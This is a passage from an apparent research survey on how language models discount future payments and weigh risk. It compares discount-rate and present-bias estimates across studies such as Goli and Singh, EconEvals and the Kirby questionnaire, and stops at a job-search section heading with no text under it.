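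If a stored value function produced Kimi K2.5's choices, it should also appear in other tasks. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how a gain or loss would feel, from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings were extremely curved, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, and eight of the nine models gave gains a larger scale than losses. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 Nano rated all the amounts in a single prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Neither the extreme curvature nor the extra weight on gains carried over consistently to choices. The models seem to construct a valuation to suit the question, so it is risky to use parameters from one format to predict behaviour in another.

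These results don't test probability weighting, because every gamble gave each outcome a 50% chance. A distorted weight on 50% would only have changed the fitted exponent for gains and losses.

### Do newer models depart more from expected utility?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared older, newer and smaller versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They found that more advanced and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and that these answers violated expected utility. Claude 2 answered one of six preference questions as most people do, Claude 3 Haiku three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus four. On questions about beliefs, such as forecasting from data, more advanced and larger models gave less human-like answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

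Most people's choices in one of Kahneman and Tversky's classic problems violate expected utility over final wealth. People who have just received $1,000 choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000, and most take the $500. People who have received $2,000 choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000, and most gamble. The final amounts are identical in the two versions, so the theory requires the same choice in both.

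The models' ages explain much of the difference between this trend and the near expected-value choices of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Bini and colleagues began their study in 2023, and the models they name date from 2023 and 2024, before training for mathematical reasoning became common. They suspect that training on human feedback made the larger models more human-like, but they did not test this. Marks and Vollberg's table shows the opposite trend, with most of the newer models closer to expected value than GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024.

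The studies also used different questions. Bini and colleagues used published problems that psychologists had designed to expose human biases, and the training text probably contains both the problems and the usual answers. Marks and Vollberg generated their gambles from a grid of amounts, so a model is less likely to have memorized them. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because two of Ge and colleagues' three pairs closely resemble Kahneman and Tversky's problems, with the numbers changed, and the reasoning models still chose by expected value.

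## Discount rates from choices between sooner and later payments

Researchers usually estimate a discount rate by offering a choice between a sum soon and a larger sum later, and varying the delay and the interest rate that the larger sum implies. Suppose the sooner payment is 1,000 and the later one, T years after it, is 1,000(1+i)^T. A chooser who discounts exponentially at an annual rate ρ values the later payment at ((1+i)/(1+ρ))^T times the sooner one, and so waits whenever i exceeds ρ, however long the delay. If ρ is 60%, this chooser refuses 1,500 a year later (i = 50%) but accepts 1,750 (i = 75%). A researcher can infer from this switch that ρ is between 50% and 75%, much as a switch on Holt and Laury's list gives a range for r.

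A hyperbolic chooser switches to the later payment at a lower interest rate when the delay between payments is longer. With k = 0.6 a year and the sooner payment a month away, the break-even annual rate is 57% for a one-year delay and 39% for a three-year delay.

All the estimates in this section are based on utility that is linear in money (r = 0), so any curvature in a language model's utility affects its fitted ρ or k.

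### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as survey participants

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, gave a grid of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The sooner payment was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later payment came after a further 1 to 36 months, with nine possible delays and seven annual interest rates from 5% to 200%, so its amount ranged from 1,004 to 27,000 tokens. The payments were in "tokens", a neutral currency, because the questions were asked in 22 languages.

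Goli and Singh prompted the model to assume it was a survey participant. They also inserted a reply in which it had already agreed to take part, to stop it from objecting that an AI has no preferences. They reversed the order of the options in half the trials. They first asked for only a choice, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and asked it to think step by step before choosing.

The table separates ten languages, such as German and Mandarin, in which speakers can describe the future without a future tense. Earlier research had linked such languages to more saving and planning. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

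| Model | Share choosing to wait | ρ, weak future tense | ρ, strong future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, immediate | 22% | not estimated | not estimated |
| GPT-4, immediate | 16% | 172–195% | 195–221% |
| GPT-4, reasoned | 34.5% | 121–137% | 130–147% |

At a rate of 195%, 1,000 tokens in a year are worth about 340 now. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 100%. The gap was smaller when real currencies replaced tokens. GPT-4's rate was 119% for dollars in English, against 4% to 30% in a comparable human study, and 129% for kroner in Danish, against human rates of 25% and 28%.

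The estimates are less precise than their intervals suggest. The grid has no interest rate between 100% and 200%, so all consistent choosers with a ρ in that range give the same answers. They wait only in the 200% row, which contains 14% of the questions. The pattern of noise determines where in the range the estimate falls. With reasoning, GPT-4 chose to wait 34.5% of the time, so at least a fifth of its answers were inconsistent with the pooled rate.

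Asking for reasoning clearly made GPT-4 more patient. The effect of language is less certain, because the intervals for the two language groups touch without reasoning and overlap with reasoning. Individual languages differed far more than the groups did. Without reasoning, GPT-4 chose the later payment 4.9% of the time in Russian and 29% in Malay. The ranking of languages also changed between models and between methods.

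GPT-4's explanations also mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the delay grew. Its fitted ρ may therefore reflect doubt about whether the payment would arrive, as well as a dislike of waiting.

### A chooser that ignores the amounts

GPT-3.5 waited about equally often at every interest rate from 5% to 200%. What would a fitted ρ mean for such a chooser? In Goli and Singh's choice rule, each option's probability is proportional to its discounted value raised to a power, which acts as the choice precision κ. The log-odds of waiting are then

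κT[ln(1+i) − ln(1+ρ)].

This is a logistic regression without an intercept. The slope on T·ln(1+i), the logarithm of the ratio between the two payments, is κ, and the slope on the delay T is −κ·ln(1+ρ), so the ratio of the two slopes gives ρ.

If the amounts don't affect the choices, the first slope is zero, and the likelihood is highest as κ approaches zero while κ·ln(1+ρ) stays fixed. This sends ρ to infinity for a chooser that usually takes the sooner payment and to −100% for one that usually waits. Estimation software would report whatever extreme value its search had reached, which would not measure how the chooser trades money against time. Goli and Singh were right not to estimate a rate for GPT-3.5. A simple count of choices would also have been misleading, because it makes GPT-3.5 look more patient than GPT-4.

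GPT-3.5's preferences have been called lexicographic, meaning that it compares dates first and amounts only if the dates are equal. Its choices did respond to the amounts when both payments fell in the same period. But a strictly lexicographic chooser would never have waited for the later payment, whereas GPT-3.5 waited in 22% of its answers, and how often it waited depended on the delay.

The missing intercept also affects GPT-4's estimates. Suppose a model has a bias toward the sooner option that is equally strong at every delay. The formula has no term for this, so the bias is included in the estimated slope on delay and raises the estimate of ρ.

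### Waiting for $1,000

Ross and colleagues also gave their nine models a waiting task, in which each question offered a choice between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and a smaller sum now. The immediate sum at which a model's choices split evenly plays the same role as a certainty equivalent. If that sum is V for a delay of t years, the hyperbolic formula gives k = (1000/V − 1)/t. For example, if a model's choices split evenly between $500 now and $1,000 in five years, k is 0.2 a year, and the formula predicts an even split between $333 now and $1,000 in ten years. Nonlinear regression finds the k that best fits all the delays together.

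Six models failed a basic consistency test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models sometimes preferred $0 now to money later, and the other two did not consistently value the $1,000 less as the delay grew. The three that passed (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment. The hyperbola explained 99% of the variation in GPT-4's switching points and 97% in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57% in Gemini's, so a single k describes Gemini poorly.

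Ross and colleagues used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 as Goli and Singh, so that version discounted steeply in both dollars and tokens, over both months and decades, and whether the sooner payment was immediate or a month away. In both studies, the model chose for itself. In the waiting task, it had to answer before giving a reason, so the explanation could not influence the choice.

### Newer models choosing for a user

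In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between 2024 and late 2025. They told each model that it was "making a choice for a user" between $100 right now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and asked it to explain its reasoning. The larger sum rose in small steps, for example from $101 to $120 for the one-year delay. They asked each question 20 times, half of them with the order of the options reversed.

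Fish and colleagues fitted a discount rate without a noise parameter. If a chooser is perfectly consistent, the share of choices in which it waits jumps from 0 to 1 at the later amount where the interest equals its discount rate. Fish and colleagues computed this step for every rate from 0% to 20% and kept the rate whose steps were closest to the observed shares. The reliability score is one minus the average remaining gap between the steps and the observed shares. They use continuous compounding, so their 11.4% corresponds to a ρ of 12.1%. The table shows half of the models, the first two from 2024 and the rest from 2025.

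| Model | Overall rate | Reliability | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
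| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

These rates are a small fraction of GPT-4's in 2023. GPT-5's discount rate hardly changes with the delay, as exponential discounting predicts. It chooses a later payment over $100 now if the later payment is larger by about 45 cents for a one-month delay, $4.80 for a year or $28 for five years. A rate near 5% is close to what savings accounts and government bonds paid in those years. GPT-5 may be comparing the later payment with the return on a safe investment, in which case the 5% would reflect expected market returns rather than a preference for earlier money.

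Gemini 3 Pro Preview's choices imply that it requires about $2.09 extra to wait one month, twice what its one-year rate implies. One of its explanations for refusing $105 in a month was that the extra $5 was less than the cost of keeping track of a future payment. Fish and colleagues suggest that a fixed cost of this kind may explain the high one-month rates. Present bias could also explain them, because the sooner payment was always immediate.

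A reliability score needs to be read together with the discount rate, because a model can ignore the amounts and still score above 0.5, the score for random answers. If such a model waited 22% of the time, as often as GPT-3.5 did, it would score about 0.64 overall. It would score 0.78 at one year and at five years, because a chooser with a 20% rate always takes the sooner payment at those delays, as this model usually would. Its fitted rate would be at the top of the search range. No model's overall rate came near that limit, so this behavior did not produce the scores in the table.

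Fish and colleagues also tested six models with one of 36 user names added to the prompt. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in discount rates and the name for almost none. This suggests that small changes in wording have little effect, but it doesn't test whether a model would choose differently for itself.

### The Kirby questionnaire

Psychologists often measure discounting with Kris Kirby's questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one after a week to about six months. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave it to four models in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. The scores are hyperbolic discount rates, k, per day, so a payment loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days.

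| Chooser | k per day | Delay that halves value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

The human figures come from Kirby's own study, which compared heroin patients with controls who had no addiction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do.

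However, the questionnaire can't distinguish patience from a simple rule that ignores the delay, because it pairs large premiums with short delays and small premiums with long ones. For instance, it offers $85 in a week against $31 today, but only $55 in 117 days against $54 today. A model that waited whenever the later sum was at least 15% larger would answer with perfect consistency and score about 0.0016. GPT-3.5 did the opposite, using the delay and ignoring the amounts.

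A second experiment on the Qwen models gives more reason for doubt. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues adjusted the delayed sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer changed. Qwen3-4B, run without reasoning, changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, and the median k at those points was 0.018. That is seven times its questionnaire score and higher than the human controls' k. The model is therefore less patient than people by this method, although it was more patient than people on the questionnaire.

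Qwen3-4B flipped on fewer questions when it reasoned first, only 10, because it often took the immediate money however large the later payment was. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which would require a k above 2.7 a day. Qwen3-8B flipped on more questions with reasoning (12) than without (8). The explanations were not always connected to the answers. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin patient, it gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but chose to wait for the $925.

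### When longer delays need smaller premiums

Estimating ρ or k presupposes that a chooser wants more compensation for a longer wait. *Sparks of Rationality* tested this without assuming a discount function, by fitting

log-odds of waiting = c₀ + c₁·delay + c₂·premium,

where the premium is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one. A chooser who discounts should have a negative c₁ and a positive c₂, so the premium needed for indifference rises with the delay. The later sums were mostly $25, $55 or $85, with delays of one week to six months, and a second set of questions used smaller amounts and delays of up to six weeks.

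For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the required premium fell as the delay grew. Most of the other models, including several that reasoned first, also failed to show the expected increase. The clear exception was Qwen3-8B, whose required premium rose with the delay both with and without reasoning, although the premiums differed between the two modes.

The design may have contributed to the disorder. In the main set, the delays rotated through the list of amounts, so each delay appeared with only a few premiums, which makes the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. But Qwen3-8B's answers to the same questions were orderly, so the design can't be the whole explanation. The other models were open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, and the result is weak evidence about larger commercial models.

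A fitted discount rate has no useful interpretation for a model like Qwen3-4B in this task. If c₁ is positive, a longer delay makes the model more likely to choose an option, and a program that allows only positive rates would report a rate near zero, which would look like extreme patience. Qwen3-4B's score of 0.0025 on the Kirby questionnaire therefore doesn't establish that it discounts later payments at all.

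### More impatient than people, or more patient?

The 2023 and 2024 studies found language models more impatient than people, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues found them more patient. Much of this disagreement is about how impatient people are. The next table converts the estimates to a common scale, the value today of $100 received later.

| Chooser and task | $100 in six months | $100 in a year |
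|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, EconEvals | $97 | $95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, EconEvals | $94 | $89 |
| People, two Danish studies | $88–89 | $78–80 |
| Claude and Gemini, Kirby questionnaire | $77 | $63 |
| GPT-4, dollars, Goli and Singh | $68 | $46 |
| GPT-4, tokens, Goli and Singh | $56–61 | $31–37 |
| Human controls, Kirby questionnaire | $30 | $17 |

A k of 0.0016 per day is equivalent to a ρ of 58% over a year, which is higher than the Danish subjects' rate. GPT-4 has the highest discount rate of the models in the table, but its rate is lower than that of Kirby's human controls. Each study compared its models correctly with its own human sample, but the discount rates of those samples differ by more than those of most of the models. One likely reason is that people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and every payment in the Kirby questionnaire is below $100. The one-year column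 extrapolates beyond that questionnaire's longest delay, though the order of the rows is the same at six months.

Reasoning accounts for some of the large differences between models, which the human benchmarks do not explain. Goli and Singh changed little besides reasoning between their two GPT-4 experiments, so their comparison isolates its effect in that model, but the discount rates with reasoning were still above 120%. The Qwen results also rule out any general claim that reasoning makes models patient.

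The range of interest rates offered can't explain the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's discount rates. Both grids include a choice between a sum and 110% of it a year later. GPT-5's fitted rate implies that it takes the later payment, while GPT-4 rarely waited even at much higher interest. Only GPT-5 was offered an immediate payment as the sooner option, and this should if anything have made waiting less attractive. A model with GPT-4's discount rate would have refused every delayed payment in EconEvals, which none of the 16 models came close to doing.

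In EconEvals, which holds the task constant across model generations, newer models do not consistently have lower discount rates, and the changes are modest. The rate fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, but rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The large drop is between studies. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo discounted more steeply than people in the waiting task, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a rate of 6.7% in EconEvals. Ten months of changes in training could explain this drop, but the prompt also changed, from having the model choose for itself to having it choose for a user who presumably wants sound financial advice. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between lotteries depended on whether it played a person or advised one, so the change in prompt could plausibly have affected patience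 too.

Results from Claude 4.5 Haiku suggest that the low rates do not carry over to every task. In a separate experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. The larger sum is the better choice at any annual discount rate below 18%, so a model with the 5.5% rate from EconEvals should always choose it. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude 4.5 Haiku chose the larger sum nearly every time when it was listed second, but only about 20% of the time when it was listed first.

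None of these studies presented the same model with the same payments both as its own choice and as a user's choice. Running a current model on Goli and Singh's grid under both instructions would show how much of the change since 2023 comes from the models and how much comes from the way the question is asked.

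## Estimating present bias

The studies of patience described so far fitted a single discount rate, so they did not test whether language models give extra weight to money available immediately. The present-bias factor β measures that extra weight, which is zero when β is 1 and grows as β falls.

### Which choices identify β

The table gives the sooner sum that a chooser values the same as a later $100, assuming linear utility, a β of 0.8 and an annual δ of 0.9.

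| Sooner payment | Later payment | Equivalent sooner sum | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| today | in 1 year | $72.00 | 100βδ |
| today | in 2 years | $64.80 | 100βδ² |
| in 1 year | in 2 years | $90.00 | 100δ |

The first and third rows offer the same one-year wait from different starting dates. Economists call the extra wait before the sooner payment a front-end delay. Dividing $72 by $90 gives 0.8, which is β. With curved utility, β is this ratio raised to the power 1 − r.

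The third row alone can't reveal β, because β multiplies both payments and cancels. Adding noise does not help. If the sooner payment a arrives after s years and the later payment b after a further t years, the log-odds of taking a are

κβδ^s(a − δ^t·b).

The choice probabilities depend on κ and β only through their product, so strong present bias cannot be distinguished from imprecise choice. Goli and Singh always put the sooner payment a month away, and their choice rule depends on the ratio of the two values, so β cancels. Their data could not support a model richer than exponential discounting.

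If δ is constant, the first two rows also yield β. Dividing $64.80 by $72 gives δ = 0.9, and dividing βδ by δ gives β. This method relies on the shape of the discount curve and is less precise. If each equivalent sum has an independent error of 5%, βδ has an error of 5%, while β has an error of 7% with the front-end delay and 11% without it. The errors in β and δ also offset each other. If the chooser's answer for two years were 5% too high, the estimates would be 0.945 for δ and 0.76 for β, but their product would still be 0.72.

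Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found the same problem in models of people making a series of decisions. The data identify the product βδ well but β and δ separately much less well, because the two enter the equations almost interchangeably. They recommend basing the estimate on preference reversals instead, which a front-end delay can reveal.

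Lengthening the second delay from two years to ten cuts the error in β from 11% to under 6%, without any front-end delay. This requires the stronger assumption that the chooser applies one δ to the whole decade.

### A β above 1 from two interest rates

Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, used this ten-year design on seven language models: five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They asked what sum X in one year, and what sum Y in ten years, would be as attractive as $100 now. The instructions said that they were interested in the model's "own preference" and that no calculation was needed. They put the questions to each model 100 times and took the median answers. If 100 = βδX and 100 = βδ¹⁰Y, then

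δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX).

Across the seven models, the median X was $105 and the median Y was $259, which give δ = 0.905 and β = 1.05. Some economists call a β above 1 future bias, and *Temptation* (2024), a paper on immediacy and certainty, allows that some people may have it. But these estimates imply that a chooser would value $100 in a month at $104 today.

Financial arithmetic explains the numbers better. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $105 in a year, and at 10% it grows to $259 in ten years. A model that applied a savings account rate to the short wait and a stock market return to the long one would give exactly these answers. The two medians may come from different models, but at least one of the seven must have answered $105 or less for one year and $259 or more for ten.

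The same thing happens with any pair of delays. If a chooser requires a continuously compounded annual return of R₁ over t₁ years and R₂ over a longer t₂ years, then

ln β = (R₂ − R₁)·t₁t₂/(t₂ − t₁).

The estimate of β is above 1 if the longer wait requires the higher annual return, and below 1 if the shorter wait does. With two answers and two unknowns, the formula always fits perfectly, so the researchers could not have detected from the data that the model was wrong. A third delay would have let them test it.

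The paper's text also conflicts with its table. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok report a δ above 1 for o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which would mean these models asked for more money after one year than after ten. But the models' median answers ranged from $100 to $110 for one year and from $150 to $310 for ten, so no pair of them can give a δ above 0.966. If δ was instead calculated for each reply, its median could exceed 1 only if about half of a model's replies asked for more after one year than after ten.

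According to the text, Gemini is the only model with a β above 1, at 1.13. Answers of $100 and $310 would produce that figure. But the table's mean, median and range for X fit only three answers of $100, three of $105 and one of $110, give or take half a dollar. Any model whose answers imply no interest over one year and some over ten has a β above 1, so at least three models must have had one. Those $100 answers may just reflect the wording of the question, which was what X "has to be at least". Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok take the odd parameters as a sign that the models can't reason well. The $100 answers are hard to defend as preferences, but using different interest rates for different horizons is ordinary financial practice.

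### Present bias without any delay

People's answers to the same two questions look very different. The table in *Artificial Finance* pools the seven models with median answers from 53 countries, giving overall medians of $200 after one year and $1,000 after ten. The implied annual return is 100% over one year and 26% over ten. This gives a δ of 0.84 and a β of 0.60, which would usually be read as severe present bias.

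In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) argue that much of this pattern comes from the difficulty of the calculation. They gave 500 people ordinary price lists with delayed payments, along with "atemporal mirrors" of the same lists, in which nothing is delayed. A typical mirror question offers $2 or "$42 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking removes 4%, and the experimenters pay the result immediately. The right answer is a matter of arithmetic. Anyone who valued the payments correctly would have a β of exactly 1, but the estimated β was 0.85.

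The participants undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. To see how this lowers β, suppose $100 shrinks by 4% at each step, and someone calculates what is left correctly but gives an answer a fifth of the way from that amount to $50. After one step, $96 is left and the person values it at $86.80. After twelve steps, $61.27 is left and the person values it at $59.02. Solving for the two parameters gives a discount factor of 0.966 per step and a β of 0.90, even though the person has no preference for immediate payment and the payments involve no waiting.

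Other results support this account. People's answers to the mirrors correlated at 0.34 with their answers about real delays. Those who felt sure of their choices discounted almost exponentially, and writing the amounts or dates as algebraic expressions made choices more hyperbolic. An earlier version of the paper, *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2023), attributes 85% of the decline in impatience over longer delays to valuation errors.

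The front-end delay test was much more reliable. With real delays, people became more patient when both payments moved into the future, but this did not happen with the mirrors. Enke and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use front-end delays rather than infer present bias from the shape of the curve. This fits the invented case above, because the drift depends on the length of the wait and would be the same from either starting date.

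The advice matters for language models too. A model answering without reasoning may misjudge compound growth, much as people do, which could produce a β below 1. A model that reasons may choose its interest rate to suit the horizon, which could produce a β above 1. Giving a model the mirrors would show how much of its β comes from arithmetic, if it answers them in the same mode as the original questions, with or without reasoning.

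### What "now" means in a prompt

Measuring present bias in people requires almost immediate payment. In a laboratory experiment in Kenya, 494 participants divided money between dates, and the researchers sent the payments to their phones. Some participants received same-day payments right after the session, and others at the close of the business day. Estimates of β ranged from 0.902 to 0.924 with immediate payment, but there was no clear present bias when the money came a few hours later.

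Those participants completed a convex time budget, a task in which people split a sum between two dates. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, and there were signs that researchers had selectively reported results that showed present bias. The estimates depended most on the type of reward. In one experiment, β was 0.70 to 0.79 for work and 0.95 to 1.09 for money. When the reward was money, the estimates also depended on how long people waited for the supposedly "current" payment.

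A language model never receives the payments it chooses between. The hypothetical payments need not be the main obstacle to estimating its present bias, since *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) concludes that people answer alike in both cases. The researchers had expected paid and hypothetical answers to differ most in β. But people answering a hypothetical question can draw on their experience of having money, whereas a model can draw only on text about it.

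Models are often asked to choose between payments now and later to someone else, as when Fish and colleagues had models choose for a user. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) uses a prompt that begins "I have an offer to take" and then gives one sum now and another later. It also records replies that amount to "it depends". A β below 1 in such a task could mean that the model assumes users need cash or expects them to be impatient, neither of which would be present bias on the model's part.

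Time also doesn't pass for a model between separate prompts. A person can abandon an earlier plan to wait, but a model in a new conversation has no earlier plan unless the researcher writes one into the prompt. A front-end delay test therefore shows only whether the model's answers depend on the date of the earlier payment.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) makes "now" more concrete by spreading the wait over simulated minutes. An immediate reward is one the model can take on the current turn. The researchers use survival methods to estimate the chance that a model gives in at each minute. The resulting curve describes persistence over an interaction, which isn't the same as the β in a choice between dated payments.

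### Reciting the research

A model's answers may come from the literature on present bias, which is part of its training text. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models an eight-row price list. Each row offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week, which fell from 20 cents in the first row to 13 in the last. The models reported the first row where they would choose to wait.

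DeepSeek switched at row 7, where the sooner payment was 14 cents. When asked how it knew, it said it had no preferences of its own and had recognised a classic experiment for measuring discount rates. It cited David Laibson's work and said people discount hyperbolically, so it had estimated where a typical person would switch. In another run it switched at row 5, and defended both answers as plausible for humans. Qwen3 also mentioned hyperbolic discounting and said it had simulated a human decision.

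A model's later explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. The answer itself makes little sense as a stable preference, and more sense as a guess about what people say when the stakes are a few cents. Switching at row 7 means preferring 15 cents to 20 cents three weeks later. At that rate, a dollar in a year would be worth less than a cent today.

DeepSeek also misapplied the theory it cited. It correctly described people as impatient about immediate rewards and more patient when both options lie in the future, but both options in this list lay in the future, so the theory gave no reason to expect special impatience. For the same reason, the data contain no information about β. Mazyaki and colleagues nevertheless describe the reasoning models' stronger preference for the sooner payment in a disaster scenario as resembling human present bias, although a higher ordinary discount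 rate would produce the same choices.

Several of the models' explanations described the payment in one week as "immediate". This could cause even a well-designed test to miss present bias. Suppose a model treats the sooner option as immediate whatever its date, and applies a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.9 to the later one. It will be indifferent between $72 on any date and $100 a year later. The front-end delay test would then estimate a β of 1 and a δ of 0.72, attributing the premium on the sooner payment to ordinary impatience.

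In role-play, a model can use its knowledge of the literature to come close to published human results. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told two Qwen3 models to answer as heroin patients, the fitted hyperbolic discount rate k rose by a factor of about 1.6 in both. In the published data, k is about 1.9 times as high for patients as for controls.

Mirrors could help to show whether a model's present bias comes from repeating textbook findings or from trouble with compounding. In the first case, β should be below 1 when the question mentions dates, but not when it asks about a sum shrunk 12 times. In the second, β should be below 1 for both questions. The test is imperfect because *Complexity and Time* may be in the training text, so the questions would need new wording.

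### Evidence from other models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, varied the starting date. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 tests per bias set in management scenarios, and found every bias in at least some models. For hyperbolic discounting, they paired a choice that starts immediately with the same choice starting in the distant future. Their score is the difference between two positions on an answer scale, divided by the larger one. It can show that the starting date matters, but it can't be converted into β, which requires the sums at which the model is indifferent.

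Other work relies on the shape of the discount curve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbola fits GPT-4o's curve closely while an exponential fits poorly, and that the hyperbolic fit improves with model size. The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. Given the results from the mirrors, the shape alone establishes neither that nor present bias.

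Fish and colleagues estimated a separate discount rate for each delay, and the sooner payment was always immediate, so their rates allow a rough calculation of β for newer models. The table applies the formula for ln β to two pairs of delays.

| Model | β from 1 month and 5 years | β from 1 year and 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.994 | 1.004 |
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 1.003 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 1.032 |
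| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1.000 | 1.009 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.987 | 0.963 |

Almost all of these values are much closer to 1 than the Kenyan estimates are. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus are within 1% of 1 with either pair, as expected of models that apply a constant interest rate on a user's behalf. The estimates in the first column are more precise, because an error of one percentage point in a one-month rate changes β by less than 0.1%, while the same error in a one-year rate changes it by more than 1%. Claude 4.5 Haiku's 1.032 could therefore come from a small error in its one-year rate.

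Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the only model in the table with a β clearly below 1, but a single β doesn't describe its choices. Fitting β and δ to its one-month and one-year rates predicts that it would require an extra $74 to wait five years for its $100, but its five-year rate implies only $57. Its required annual return keeps falling after the first year, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic model allows only a single penalty on delay followed by a constant rate.

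## Discount factors from sequential decisions

Researchers can also infer patience without offering dated payments. An unemployed person who turns down a job gives up wages now for the chance of a better offer later, so a more patient searcher holds out for a higher wage. When a language model plays the searcher, researchers can infer its discount factor δ from the lowest wage it accepts.

### From a reservation wage to δ

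In the version that the economist John McCall published in 1970, an unemployed worker receives one wage offer w each period. A worker who accepts earns w in that period and every later one. A worker who refuses gets a benefit c and a new offer in the next period. If there is also a probability q of dying each period, the worker gives each period a weight of D = δ(1−q) relative to the one before. The value of an offer then satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision today in terms of the decisions that can follow it:

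v(w) = max{ w/(1−D), c + D·E[v(w′)] }.

The first term is the value of accepting, w + Dw + D²w and so on. The second is the value of refusing, where w′ is the next offer. Only the first term depends on w, so the best policy is to accept every offer above some threshold R, the reservation wage, and refuse every offer below it. At w = R the two terms are equal, which gives

R − c = [D/(1−D)] · E[max(w′ − R, 0)].

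The left side is what the worker loses today by refusing an offer of R. The expectation on the right is the average amount by which the next offer exceeds R, counting offers below R as zero. The factor D/(1−D) is the weight on receiving that amount in every later period.

Suppose the benefit is $100 a day, offers are normally distributed with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $50, and the worker has a 2% chance of dying each day. A worker with a reservation wage of $200 loses $100 today by refusing an offer of that amount. Half of all offers are higher, by $40 on average, so the expected improvement is about $20 a day. The worker is indifferent when D/(1−D) times this improvement equals the $100 loss, so D/(1−D) is about 5 and D is 0.834. Dividing D by the survival probability of 0.98 gives a δ of 0.85.

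| Reservation wage | Expected improvement | δ per day |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $81.16 | 0.20 |
| $150 | $54.17 | 0.49 |
| $200 | $19.95 | 0.85 |
| $250 | $4.17 | 0.99 |

With δ = 1, the worker's reservation wage would be $257, so a higher one would require a δ above 1. A reservation wage below $100 would require a negative δ.

Because a period lasts only a day, ordinary human patience falls at the very top of this scale. An annual discount rate of 5% also gives a reservation wage of $257, to the nearest dollar. An annual rate of 200%, close to what Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4 from dated payments, gives $254. A reservation wage of $200 would require far greater impatience, with a δ of 0.85 a day, at which $100 in a month is worth 76 cents now.

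### Job search with eight open-weight models

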